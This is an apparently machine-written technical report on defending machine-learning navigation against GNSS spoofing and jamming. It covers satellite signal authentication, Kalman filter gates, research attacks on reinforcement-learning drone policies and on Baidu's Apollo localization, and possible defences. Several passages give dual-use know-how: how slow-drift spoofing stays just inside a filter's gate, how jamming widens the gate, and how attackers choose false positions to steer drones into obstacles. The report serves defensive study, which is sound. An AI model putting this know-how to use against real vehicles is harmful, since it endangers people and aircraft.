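# Defending machine-learning navigation and timing against spoofing and jamming by sensor fusion

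## Satellite navigation, interference and the consistency test in sensor fusion

Positioning, navigation and timing (PNT) means knowing where one is, how one is moving and what time it is. Drones, cars, ships and phones get most of this information from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo. The signals are very weak when they arrive, and most carry nothing that shows who sent them, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Sensor fusion combines measurements from different sensors into one estimate of position and motion. It offers a defence because a false satellite position will often disagree with what the accelerometers, cameras or laser scanners measure.

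Machine learning makes interference with satellite navigation more dangerous, because a model that steers a drone or plans a car's path usually accepts position and time inputs without checking them. Many such models also run on edge systems, which do their computing on board with limited power and often have no reliable link to a server, so a defense that needs a data connection may not work on them.

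### How a receiver gets position and time

A navigation satellite broadcasts a repeating pattern of bits, its ranging code. Most signals also carry a slow stream of data, the navigation message, which contains the satellite's orbit and clock corrections. The receiver holds a copy of the code and slides it along in time until it lines up with the incoming signal. The shift gives the interval between broadcast and reception, and so, as Cole and Shah (2026), in *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package*, explain, an estimate of the distance. Each satellite then yields one equation:

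$$\rho_i = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{s}_i \rVert + c\,b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the measured delay multiplied by the speed of light $c$, $\mathbf{s}_i$ is the position of satellite $i$, $\mathbf{x}$ is the receiver's position, $b$ is the error of the receiver's clock and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Engineers call $\rho_i$ a pseudorange because the clock error lengthens or shortens every measured distance by the same amount, about 300 metres for each microsecond of error. The equations have four unknowns (three coordinates and the clock error), so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Solving for $b$ also makes a cheap receiver a very good clock, and many devices use one to keep time.

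GPS satellites orbit at an altitude of 20,200 kilometres, according to the U.S. Space Force (2026). On the ground, the civil signal delivers roughly $10^{-16}$ watts to the antenna, which is less than the receiver's own thermal noise. The receiver can detect the signal only because it has the code in advance. Because received power falls with the square of the distance, a transmitter 20 kilometres away can match the satellite's signal at the antenna with about a millionth of the satellite's power.

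Civil satellite signals are also vulnerable because their specifications are public. The US government publishes them so that anyone can build a receiver, but a spoofer can use the same documents to learn exactly what a genuine signal looks like. As of April 2026, the oldest civil signal, L1 C/A, was the one that the U.S. Space Force delivered as fully operational, while the newer L2C was still classed as pre-operational. L1 C/A carries no signature that a receiver could use to authenticate it.

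### Jamming, spoofing and slow drift

Each September, Norwegian authorities jam and spoof satellite navigation signals around the Arctic island of Andøya for a week so that manufacturers and agencies can test their equipment against real radio signals. The European Space Agency's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* explains the difference between jamming and spoofing using the blue dot on a phone's map. Jamming makes the dot turn grey and disappear, while spoofing leaves it on the map in the wrong place.

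Jamming raises the noise until the receiver can no longer match its stored code to a satellite signal, and it stops producing a position. In spoofing, the code matches a forged signal, so the receiver solves the same four equations but calculates the wrong position, and its own quality indicators may look excellent. Most downstream software handles the missing value caused by jamming far better than the wrong value caused by spoofing.

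ESA lists a third kind of interference, meaconing, in which someone captures real satellite signals and rebroadcasts them nearby. All the rebroadcast signals passed through the capturing antenna, so the receiver computes that antenna's position. The detour also adds the same delay to every signal. This delay ends up in the clock term $b$ of the pseudorange equation, so the receiver's clock runs late.

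At Andøya, simple receivers produced obvious errors. Map markers appeared in lakes or out at sea, a sports app recorded endless circles at impossible speeds, and smart watches jumped to the wrong time. Errors this crude are easy to catch with a rule as simple as a speed limit. Slow-drift spoofing is harder to detect because the false position starts at or near the true one and moves away so gradually that each step looks like ordinary noise.

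### The North Sea event of 9 November 2026

On the evening of 9 November 2026, satellite navigation degraded over the Netherlands and neighbouring countries. Hexbird's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026), an analysis of aircraft tracking data, dates the interference from 17:08 to 17:27 UTC and counts about 80 aircraft that lost GPS. Another tracking site, GPSwise, counted around 50, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). The counts may differ partly because the higher one, as reported in UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026), also covers Belgium, eastern England and northwestern Germany.

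The Dutch air traffic control service, LVNL, gave a much smaller figure of seven, but it counted only flights whose satellite-guided approaches to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport were disrupted by the interference. According to Up in the Sky's *KLM-piloot meldt gps-storing tijdens nadering Schiphol* (2026), one KLM crew reported that both of the aircraft's GPS systems had failed. All seven aircraft landed safely with help from controllers, and LVNL saw no risk to safety. Airliners also have the Instrument Landing System, which guides them to the runway with signals from the ground. It provides an absolute reference, a source of position that does not depend on GNSS, which a small drone over the same water would probably have lacked.

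Nobody had established the cause by mid-November. LVNL considered jamming likely, and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure was investigating. Hexbird's fit, which uses lines of sight, places the source at sea level north of the island of Texel. A transmitter that low can reach only aircraft above its horizon, so the pattern of affected and unaffected flights narrows down where it can have been. UA.News puts the source 148 to 204 kilometres from Texel and reports that six Russian-flagged vessels were in the wider area. Up in the Sky correctly notes that this does not prove the signal came from them.

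Hexbird also found that the daily map of GPSJAM, a public site that tracks interference, stayed green that day. The map therefore missed an event that disrupted approaches to one of Europe's main airports, and public counts of such events may well be too low. It was not the first such event over the Netherlands in 2026. IO+ mentions 58 aircraft affected in July, though jamming there remains rare compared with Eastern Europe. Pultarova (2026), in *'It's quite a bit more than we expected'*, reported in June that an experimental satellite had for the first time mapped GPS jamming across Europe and the Middle East from space.

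### What signal authentication covers

The obvious defense against forged signals is for satellites to sign them. A receiver uses the navigation message and the signal's measured travel time, and *On the Limits of Cross-Authentication Checks for GNSS Signals* (2023) distinguishes authentication schemes by which of these they protect. Data authentication shows that the message is genuine, while ranging authentication works on the code itself and so protects the measured travel time.

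Galileo already authenticates its navigation data through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which entered public testing in November 2021 and service on 24 July 2025, according to *From Testing to Operations* (2025) by EUSPA, the EU agency that runs Galileo's services. The satellites interleave the message with short authentication tags, computed with a secret key that they publish a little later. A receiver that has stored the message and the tag can then use the published key to check that they match. A forger who learns the key when it is published is too late to use it. The receiver needs no secrets of its own, only a certified public key and the approximate time, which lets it confirm that the message arrived before the tag's key was published.

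OSNMA does not protect against jamming, as the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) states. Its unpredictable tags prevent a forger from composing a complete signal in advance, but it does not protect the travel times, so a genuine message relayed with altered delays still passes the check.

The Signal Authentication Service (SAS) is meant to close that gap by encrypting the ranging code on another Galileo frequency, E6. A server sends users stretches of the code over the internet, encrypted with OSNMA keys that the satellites have not yet published, as the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes. Once the satellites publish the key, the receiver can decrypt the stretch and compare it with what it recorded. On 16 September 2026 five operational satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours,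 and receivers at Andøya and in the Netherlands computed their positions from it. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* calls this the first real-world positioning with SAS. Validation and accreditation are due in 2027, before the service can open.

GPS is further behind. Chimera, the scheme under trial, replaces small pieces of the ranging code with unpredictable markers. The receiver records the signal, gets the key afterwards and checks whether the markers were in the right places. Chimera is one of the experiments on NTS-3, a US Air Force Research Laboratory test satellite that launched in August 2025, about three years later than planned. Cole and Shah report that an adaptation is being proposed for GPS itself. *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise*, by Hansen and Skalski (2026) at the US Department of Transportation, sets out a plan to authenticate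 data and ranging within the newer L1C, L2C and L5 signals, and to use a separate channel to authenticate the open navigation data. It gives no start date.

Each of these schemes requires something that older receivers lack. OSNMA uses a Galileo signal that most devices already pick up, but an old device lacks the protocol and the keys, and whether it gets them depends on its manufacturer. SAS requires an antenna and electronics for E6, plus an internet connection. Chimera requires a receiver that can track the newer GPS signals and store raw recordings until the key arrives. A GPS-only device built for L1 C/A cannot use any of the signatures planned for the newer signals. The separate channel for navigation data might help it, but only with new software and a way to receive the channel.

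Even a fully equipped receiver must wait between authentication checks. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) gives intervals of 1.5 or 6 seconds for users with a secure network link and 3 minutes for a receiver on its own. A car at a motorway speed of 30 metres per second covers 5.4 kilometres in three minutes. During that time, and during any jamming, the vehicle has only its other sensors to rely on.

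### Four ways PNT enters a machine-learning system

How much damage a false position does depends on where it enters the software. In the simplest case, it is an input to a model. A neural network that steers a drone may receive inputs several times a second that include the drone's coordinates and the direction and distance to its goal. If the reported position is ten metres too far east, the network steers correctly for a drone ten metres east of the real one.

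Self-driving cars often carry detailed maps of lanes, stop lines, traffic lights and speed limits, and their software uses the estimated position to look up the part that applies. If the estimate is wrong, the software retrieves a correct description of a different place. The planner may then steer for a lane centre a metre to the side of the real one, or the perception system may search for a traffic light in the wrong corner of the image, even though neither component has malfunctioned.

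Sensor fusion also depends on timestamps to align data from different sensors. Software can correctly combine a camera frame with a laser sweep only if it has accurate relative timing for the two, and many systems set that clock by GNSS. At 30 metres per second, a mismatch of 50 milliseconds between two sensors shifts one picture against the other by 1.5 metres. This happens when one sensor uses a false time and another does not. A steady error shared by all sensors on board does not cause this misalignment.

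The last way interference can affect a model is through its training data. Developers often record GNSS positions during test drives and use them as labels, the answers a model learns to reproduce. For instance, a model that estimates speed from camera images may learn from speeds recorded by the satellite receiver. If interference corrupted part of the recording, the model learns the error and keeps it after the interference ends. Filtering a vehicle's position in real time does not correct that error.

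Spoofing along the first of these routes resembles an attack better known from computer vision, the adversarial example: an input altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the textbook form the attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, with its size held below some limit $\epsilon$, such that the model $f$ produces a different answer:

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon$$

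The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a stop sign that a model misclassifies after a few pixels are altered. GNSS spoofing alters the radio signal outside the computer, and the model's answer is often correct for the false position. The term fits best where an attacker picks the false position for its effect on the model's output. Even then, the limit $\epsilon$ on the alteration usually depends in vision on what a person would notice, whereas in navigation it depends on what the consistency tests in front of the model let through. The engineers who set those tests therefore partly determine how large an attack can be.

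### Inertial sensors, laser scanners and cameras

Nearly every vehicle that navigates by itself carries an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a set of accelerometers and gyroscopes that sense motion without any outside signal. Software adds up the measured accelerations to get velocity, then adds up the velocity to get position. A radio transmitter can't alter this calculation, so the IMU is a natural check against spoofing. But the IMU measures only change, and its small errors add up, so the position estimate gets worse with every minute it goes uncorrected.

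A laser scanner, or LiDAR, measures distances to surrounding surfaces many thousands of times a second. Software can match two successive scans to find how far the vehicle moved between them, but position estimates built up this way drift. It can also match a scan to a stored map, which gives the vehicle's absolute position. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization* points out that LiDAR and GPS have complementary strengths. GPS works well under open sky and badly between buildings, which block and reflect its signals, whereas LiDAR needs nearby structures to match against, which are scarce in an empty field.

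Cameras can also measure either motion or position. Visual odometry tracks points from frame to frame and estimates the vehicle's motion from how they shift. With a single camera, a small movement near small objects looks the same as a large movement near large ones, so another sensor is needed to fix the scale. Recognising a mapped landmark or a painted lane line locates the vehicle. Darkness, fog and repetitive scenery affect both uses.

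Whether a sensor is absolute or relative matters more for detecting spoofing than how precise it is. A relative sensor can reveal that the satellite-derived position has moved in a way the vehicle did not, but it cannot detect false motion slow enough to fall within its own drift. An absolute reference measures the accumulated position error, so it will detect slow false motion once the error grows large enough.

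### The Kalman filter and its gate

A Kalman filter usually combines these measurements. It predicts the vehicle's state, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, weighting the two by their uncertainties. The state $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of numbers, typically position, velocity, orientation and the IMU's biases. The filter also keeps a covariance matrix $P$, which describes how uncertain each number is and how their errors are correlated.

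In the prediction step the filter moves the state forward in time:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^- = F\hat{\mathbf{x}} + B\mathbf{u}, \qquad P^- = FPF^\top + Q$$

The matrix $F$ describes how the state evolves by itself, such as position changing with velocity, and $B\mathbf{u}$ adds the motion the IMU measured. The hat marks an estimate, and the minus sign marks a value before the correction. $Q$ is the uncertainty each prediction adds, so $P$ tends to grow until a measurement arrives.

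When one does, the filter computes the innovation, the difference between what the sensor reports and what the filter predicted it would report:

$$\boldsymbol{\nu} = \mathbf{z} - H\hat{\mathbf{x}}^-, \qquad S = HP^-H^\top + R$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the measurement, $H$ picks out the part of the state that the sensor measures, and $R$ is the sensor's noise. $S$ is the expected size of the innovation, in variance terms: the prediction's uncertainty plus the sensor's. The correction follows from the gain $K$:

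$$K = P^-H^\top S^{-1}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \hat{\mathbf{x}}^- + K\boldsymbol{\nu}, \qquad P = (I-KH)P^-$$

When the prediction is uncertain and the sensor is precise, the gain is large and the estimate moves most of the way to the measurement. In the opposite case, the estimate hardly moves.

Nothing so far protects the filter from a false measurement. That is the job of the gate, the threshold test that rejects a measurement whose innovation is too large for its expected uncertainty:

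$$d^2 = \boldsymbol{\nu}^\top S^{-1}\boldsymbol{\nu} \le \gamma$$

If the filter's model is right and the noise is Gaussian, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the measurement has components. For a single component, $d^2$ is below 3.841 for 95 per cent of good readings, so a gate with $\gamma$ set to that value will reject one good reading in twenty on average.

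In its most common form, the consistency test compares the satellite position with a prediction built from the vehicle's other measurements and from earlier satellite positions. The prediction is therefore not independent of the satellite data, and errors in positions the test accepted earlier can carry over into it.

### One step and many

A filter that tracks a single number, say the distance of a car from the left edge of the road, shows how this works out. Let the predicted variance be $P^- = 0.04$ m² (a standard deviation of 0.2 metres) and the GNSS variance $R = 0.09$ m² (0.3 metres). Then $S = 0.13$ m², and the gain is $K = 0.04/0.13 \approx 0.31$. With $\gamma = 3.841$ the largest innovation that passes is

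$$|\nu|_{\max} = \sqrt{3.841 \times 0.13} \approx 0.71 \text{ m}$$

and it moves the estimate by $0.31 \times 0.71 \approx 0.22$ metres. A spoofed jump of 50 metres gives $d^2 \approx 19{,}000$ and has no effect at all. Against crude spoofing the gate works very well.

Multiplying gain and limit gives the largest shift that one accepted reading can cause:

$$\Delta_{\max} = P^-\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{P^- + R}}$$

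A designer can reduce the possible shift by declaring the satellite receiver noisier than it is. A GNSS variance of 0.36 m² lets through larger innovations, up to 1.24 metres, but cuts the shift to about 0.12 metres because the gain falls faster than the gate widens. The filter then makes less use of good satellite positions. Loosening the gate instead to $\gamma = 6.635$ means it rejects only one genuine reading in a hundred, but raises the possible shift to 0.29 metres.

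The filter's own uncertainty has the strongest effect. Suppose jamming blocks satellite positions until $P^-$ grows to 1 m². The gate then accepts an innovation of about 2 metres, which moves the estimate 1.9 metres in one step. Jamming can therefore cause the gate to accept later spoofed positions that it would otherwise have rejected, even though the filter applies its equations correctly.

If the false readings continue and each sits just inside the gate, the estimate moves another 0.22 metres each time. This assumes that the uncertainty returns to 0.04 m² before each reading and that the prediction comes from the IMU alone. After ten readings, the estimate is 2.2 metres off, more than half the width of a typical lane, and the gate has not rejected anything. The gate limits each shift but not the total error, because each prediction starts from the previous, already shifted estimate and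 so the innovation never grows.

These figures are an upper bound, since reaching them requires an attacker to know the filter's estimate exactly, which is hard to achieve against a moving vehicle. Without spoofing, innovations scatter around zero, so ten in a row near the limit on the same side would be very unusual. A test on the average of ten innovations detects this pattern, because the average should stay within about 0.22 metres and here it is 0.71. To pass that test as well, a stealthy attack, one built to keep every detector statistic below its alarm threshold, has to slow to roughly 0.07 metres per reading, so the drift takes about three times as long to reach the same place. Longer averages slow it further, but a test on innovations alone does not stop it, and in a real vehicle the test must also tolerate the small persistent errors of sensors that are not under attack.

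An absolute reference pulls the estimate back towards the true position with each reading. Suppose a laser scanner matched to a map, as accurate as the GNSS receiver, corrects the estimate after every satellite reading. Ignoring noise, the error would level off at about 0.71 metres instead of growing indefinitely, provided the filter accepted every scanner reading. But those readings must also pass a gate, and as the estimate drifts, the scanner's correct readings differ from it more and more. With the numbers above, the scanner's innovation reaches 0.68 metres in the fifth round, exceeding its gate of 0.67 metres, so the filter rejects the scanner's correct reading after accepting the false satellite one.

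## A drone steered by reinforcement learning and misled about its position

Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, trained a neural network to fly a drone around obstacles and then gave it false positions without altering the camera image. All their results come from simulators, and they transmitted no radio signals.

### The policy and its inputs

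Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step $t$ the program receives a description of its situation, the state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and gets a number in return, the reward $r$. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, and training adjusts it to maximise the sum of future rewards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below one, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. For a drone, the reward typically rises with progress towards a target and falls after a collision. The policy learns to go round a tree without a hand-written rule, over many simulated flights, a lot of which end in collisions.

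Jung and colleagues used an algorithm called TD3, which trains two kinds of network together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and training shifts the actor towards actions with high estimates. After training, the drone flies using only the actor.

The actor's main input is a depth image, in which each pixel holds the distance to the nearest surface. Convolution layers, which slide small filters across the image, condense it into a list of features. The network then appends the target's distance and its direction relative to the drone's heading. A few more layers turn the combined list into a speed and a change of heading, ten times a second. According to Jung and colleagues, most recent systems of this kind use this layout because a couple of numbers mixed with a whole image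 from the start might have too little effect on training.

The drone does not measure that distance and direction. Its software computes them from the target's coordinates $\mathbf{x}_{\text{tar}}$, the autopilot's estimated position $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the heading $\psi$:

$$d = \lVert \mathbf{x}_{\text{tar}} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert, \qquad \beta = \angle(\mathbf{x}_{\text{tar}} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \psi$$

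Here $\angle$ stands for the compass direction of a vector. Any error in $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ therefore passes straight into both inputs.

### How a position error becomes a turn

Suppose the target lies straight ahead at distance $d$ and the estimated position is wrong by $e$ metres to the side. The apparent bearing of the target then turns by

$$\Delta\beta = \arctan\frac{e}{d}$$

A sideways position error of 10 metres turns the bearing to the target by 5.7° when the target is 100 metres away and by 26.6° when it is 20 metres away. The distance input changes much less, from 100 to 100.5 metres in the first case and from 20 to 22.4 metres in the second. A 10-metre error along the line of flight leaves the bearing unchanged but makes a target 20 metres away appear to be 10 or 30 metres away.

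The timing of the error also affects the drone's path. If the 10-metre offset is present from the start, the drone turns slightly once and flies straight to a point 10 metres beside the target. If the offset appears only in the last 20 metres, the drone turns sharply. If it grows during the flight, the path curves throughout. Over an empty field, the only consequence in each case is that the drone misses the target.

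### Why the depth image does not prevent the collision

Near an obstacle, the same two numbers also affect how the network responds to the image. Jung and colleagues point out that the drone cannot decide whether to swerve from direction alone. If a wall and the target are both ahead, the drone should fly on if the target is in front of the wall and go round if the target is behind it. The depth image can be identical in both cases, so the policy has to learn to respond to it differently depending on the target's distance.

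A false position can make a target behind a wall appear to be in front of it. For example, a drone may be 15 metres from a wall, with its target 30 metres away on the far side. A 20-metre error along the line of flight makes the target appear 10 metres away, five metres short of the wall. The image still shows the wall at 15 metres, but in training, where positions were correct, flying on was the right response to these inputs.

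The late join probably makes this worse. In simplified form, the first layer after the join computes

$$\mathbf{z} = W_I\,\phi(I) + W_p\,\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{b}$$

where $\phi(I)$ is the list of image features, $\mathbf{p}$ contains the distance and direction, and the matrices $W_I$ and $W_p$ hold learned weights. A false position that changes $\mathbf{p}$ by $\Delta\mathbf{p}$ changes this sum by $W_p\,\Delta\mathbf{p}$, whatever the image shows. Later layers could suppress the change when an obstacle is close, but training on correct positions gives them little reason to. Jung and colleagues argue from the network's structure that the position inputs have a large influence. They did not measure it, for example by varying one input while holding the other fixed, although the collisions they produced are consistent with the argument.

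### Two attacks, without and with a gate

In the first threat model, no detector checks the false position before the policy uses it. The attacker runs a copy of the policy on many candidate positions and picks one that makes the policy steer towards an obstacle. The attacker must know the trained policy, the drone's true position and the depth image, which Jung and colleagues assume can be reconstructed from the drone's position and the direction it faces. They concede that these requirements are as strict as those for ordinary adversarial examples. They tested the attack in AirSim, a flight simulator with realistic graphics. The attacked drone left its course and crashed, while on the same mission without the attack it reached its target.

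The second model adds PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. PX4 estimates position with an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for non-linear motion. The filter's gate rejects a satellite reading when a "test ratio" based on the innovation exceeds 1, and a long run of rejections counts as a sign of spoofing or a faulty sensor. To measure how much error the gate lets through, Jung and colleagues ran PX4 in another simulator, Gazebo, and altered the satellite readings before they reached the autopilot. The estimated position moved roughly 39 metres away from the true one over 35 seconds, while the test ratio stayed below 1.

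They then returned to AirSim and let the false offset grow by no more than 0.1 metres per control step, about the rate PX4 had accepted. The drone started 100 metres from an obstacle. In one layout the target lay 50 metres behind the obstacle on the same line, and in the other it lay 30 metres to the side of that line. The attacked drone hit the obstacle both times. The second collision is more striking because a straight course to that target passes about 20 metres from the obstacle, so the false position had to pull the drone sideways into it. The depth image did not correct the course.

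This attacker needs neither the policy nor access to the autopilot. Jung and colleagues say that the drone's true position is enough, and that radar or visual observation could supply it. But their method also uses the coordinates of the target and the obstacle, and an outsider would often have to guess the target.

The paper shows individual flights but gives no collision rate, so it does not show how often the attack would work. The learned policy and the PX4 filter also never ran together. The AirSim flights relied on the assumption that PX4 would accept the offsets, but a drone that swerves and brakes near an obstacle produces different innovations from the one in the Gazebo run. A stricter comparison with the inertial sensors might catch some of these attacks, though the same group has worked on evading inertial checks.

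### A collision check that does not use the target

If the trouble is that one network handles both the target and the obstacles, the obvious remedy is a separate check that knows nothing of the target. Misyats, Harms and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, built one into PX4. For a drone at $\mathbf{p}$ and an obstacle point at $\mathbf{p}_i$ it requires

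$$\lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{p} \rVert^2 - \varepsilon^2 \ge 0$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest distance allowed. A depth sensor measures the difference $\mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{p}$ directly, so the drone's position on the map drops out. Whenever the flight controller asks for an acceleration, the filter substitutes the closest one that does not bring the drone towards this limit too fast.

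In a real flight along a university hallway, a person with a joystick tried to crash a small quadrotor. The filter steered it over and around the obstacles and stopped it in front of a wall. The joystick can reasonably represent a spoofed policy because the filter corrects a bad command in the same way whatever caused it. The basic calculation took 0.4 milliseconds for 200 obstacle points on the drone's own computer, fast enough for an edge system. Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025), in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, flight-tested a related filter on a quadrotor with a LiDAR, indoors and outdoors, against a policy written to collide.

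The PX4 filter has no information about obstacles outside the sensor's field of view, and it is sensitive to bad range readings. Misyats and colleagues did not test it under spoofing. The filter uses the drone's velocity, which in their flights came from a camera and inertial sensors. On a drone that takes its velocity partly from GNSS, a slow drift could make the approach to a wall appear slower than it is, and the filter would brake late.

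The check can also be learned. *SIGN* (2025) trains a collision predictor alongside the policy and corrects the policy's action until the predicted chance of a collision falls below one half. Its obstacle tests with PX4 were simulated. The filter in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) needs only an ordinary colour camera, and it raised the share of collision-free runs for several policies in simulation and in real tests.

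A drone with such a check can still fly safely to the wrong place. Silva (2026), in *A Security-Aware Edge Artificial Intelligence Framework for Robust Autonomous Decision-Making*, therefore combined a command check with a monitor on the Kalman filter's innovations. The command check blocks any command that would bring the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle or that arrives during a position alert. Silva flew a real quadrotor and added a growing position error in software. The monitor alone detected 78 per cent of attacks, the command check alone 73 per cent, and the two together 92 per cent. The full system cut unsafe commands by more than 85 per cent.

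Detection took an average of 180 milliseconds in the spoofing flights. If the false position had drifted at one metre per second, as in Jung and colleagues' attack, the error by then would have been 18 centimetres, well within ordinary satellite noise, so Silva's drift was probably much faster. The drone returns home if an alert lasts more than two seconds, which is risky unless it can find its way without the spoofed signal.

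### Training on wrong positions

Developers routinely add noise to a policy's inputs in training, but far too little to prepare it for spoofing. The drone policy in *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation* (2026) trained with random position errors of at most 0.1 metres. Policies can cope with larger errors, at least when the errors are random and not chosen to do harm. In *Macro-Action Topological Navigation under Noisy Localization using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent looking for a single target succeeded in every episode with exact positions and in 90.3 per cent of episodes with a typical error of 3.8 metres.

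Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, trained a drone policy on errors chosen to degrade its performance. They increased the size of these errors in stages, keeping the critic's prediction errors at each stage close to those of the stage before. They then tested the policy in simulation on types of spoofing not used in training. Under a constant false offset, it completed 99 to 100 per cent of missions, against 20 to 24 per cent for the best of the other policies trained for robustness. A policy with no robustness training outperformed several that had it, so training a policy against one kind of error can make it perform worse against another.

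These missions counted as complete if the drone reached its destination within 500 steps, even if it came too close to something on the way. The size of the offset also matters, because the policy cannot detect a constant offset. It has no camera and computes its distances to the target and the obstacles from the satellite position. Training can teach it to keep wider margins, but cannot teach it to find its true position. In one of the paper's supplementary tests, the offset was 0.05 units on a route of about 13 units. That is a tenth of the distance at which the reward treats the target as reached. With an offset many times larger, even a perfectly robust policy would arrive at the wrong place.

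A second attack made obstacles appear farther away than they were. Most policies still reached the goal, and the adapted policy needed up to 22 per cent fewer steps than the best robust competitor. It also showed the smallest gap between apparent and true clearance, which Panda and colleagues interpret as a more accurate assessment of the risk. A simpler explanation is that the policy stayed farther from obstacles, where the attack was weaker.

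Another approach is to train several policies and switch between them in flight. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, select whichever policy best limits the shift in the critic's estimates. In simulated attacks, including spoofing, this gave more conflict-free flights than any fixed robust policy they compared it with, but switching does not recover the drone's true position either.

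### Passing uncertainty to the policy

A policy could also receive the position with a measure of how far to trust it. *Navigation with RF Cues* (2026) does something similar for a robot that looks for its goal by radio, giving the policy the estimated goal, its uncertainty and a memory of earlier estimates. Haro, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation*, trained a robot policy to treat a planned path as optional advice. When they badly degraded the path, the policy performed about as well as a baseline. Neither study tested false satellite positions.

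Giving the policy the filter's uncertainty as an input ought to help under jamming, because the policy could learn to slow down or rely more on the depth image as that uncertainty grows. If spoofed readings pass the gate, however, the filter accepts them as valid and its uncertainty stays low, so the policy would receive a wrong position marked as reliable. A running average of the innovations, or the disagreement with an absolute reference, would probably be a more useful input.

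### Detecting slow drift from the critic

The critic, normally used only in training, can also detect spoofing. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) keep it running in flight and record its estimate $q_t$ at every step. In their simulation, the estimates rise toward zero as the drone nears its goal on a normal flight, but stay low under spoofing.

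To find the moment of change, the detector keeps a probability for each possible run length $l_t$, the number of steps since the estimates last changed their behaviour. With each new estimate, a run either continues or ends:

$$P(l_t = l+1) \propto (1-H)\,P(l_{t-1}=l)\,p(q_t \mid l)$$

$$P(l_t = 0) \propto H \sum_l P(l_{t-1}=l)\,p(q_t \mid l)$$

$H$ is the assumed chance of a change at any step, and $p(q_t \mid l)$ measures how well the new estimate fits a run of length $l$. After a real change, new estimates fit the long runs poorly, so probability shifts to the short ones. The detector raises an alarm when the most probable run length falls to or below a set threshold.

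Panda and Guo tested the detector in 20 simulated episodes and describe its accuracy as near-perfect. It did better than a neural network trained on normal sequences, a standard statistical change test and thresholds on signal properties. However, the attack gradually moved the estimated position to a fixed point over 50 steps, after which the estimate no longer depended on the drone's movements. That disrupts the mission enough to show up in the critic's estimates, but a small lasting offset might not.

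The critic also bases its estimates on the false position. It can flag an attack that makes the flight appear to be going badly, but an attack that makes obstacles appear farther away could leave its estimates unchanged or raise them. Panda and Guo leave responses to an alarm, such as switching to other sensors, for future work.

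## How false satellite positions defeated the sensor fusion in Baidu's Apollo driving software

The PX4 drone in Jung and colleagues' simulations had no absolute reference for correcting its position estimate. A self-driving car usually has one, because it matches laser scans to a stored map several times a second. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) showed that false satellite positions could still move the position estimate in Baidu's Apollo driving software far enough to put a car off the road or into the oncoming lane. Until then, researchers had generally believed that this kind of fusion could defeat spoofing in practice. Shen and colleagues inserted the false positions into recorded and simulated sensor data and transmitted no radio signals.

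### How Apollo finds its position

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2017) describe the system, which they built at Baidu, in *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion*. A Kalman filter combines data from an IMU, a satellite receiver and a LiDAR. The filter uses the IMU data to make its predictions, 200 times a second. The satellite receiver and the LiDAR each supply an absolute position. The receiver uses real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), which compares the phase of the satellites' carrier waves with measurements from a fixed ground station and can reach centimetre accuracy under open sky.

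Apollo's LiDAR map is a grid in which each cell holds the average height of the ground and how strongly it reflects laser light. The software tries many small offsets around the predicted position, scores how well the current scan fits the map at each, and averages the best-fitting offsets. It also uses the spread of the scores to give the filter a variance for the LiDAR position. This variance is small when the scores have a single sharp peak and large on stretches of road where many offsets fit about equally well.

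In the recording that Shen and colleagues used, the filter received position corrections from satellites once a second and from LiDAR five times a second. Both kinds of correction had to pass a chi-squared gate.

Baidu's stated accuracy of 0.054 metres is the root-mean-square horizontal error over 48 kilometres of ordinary roads, where the largest error was 0.551 metres. Without the satellite receiver, the typical error rose only to 0.075 metres. On roads where tall buildings or trees weakened the signals, the system was slightly more accurate without satellite positions (0.070 metres) than with them (0.073 metres).

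Baidu kept the satellite receiver for places where LiDAR fails. Wan and colleagues show one such place, where the map was out of date and the LiDAR position was poor, but the satellite position kept the fused estimate accurate. The receiver is therefore most useful when LiDAR is least reliable, which is also when Shen and colleagues found that a false satellite position does the most damage.

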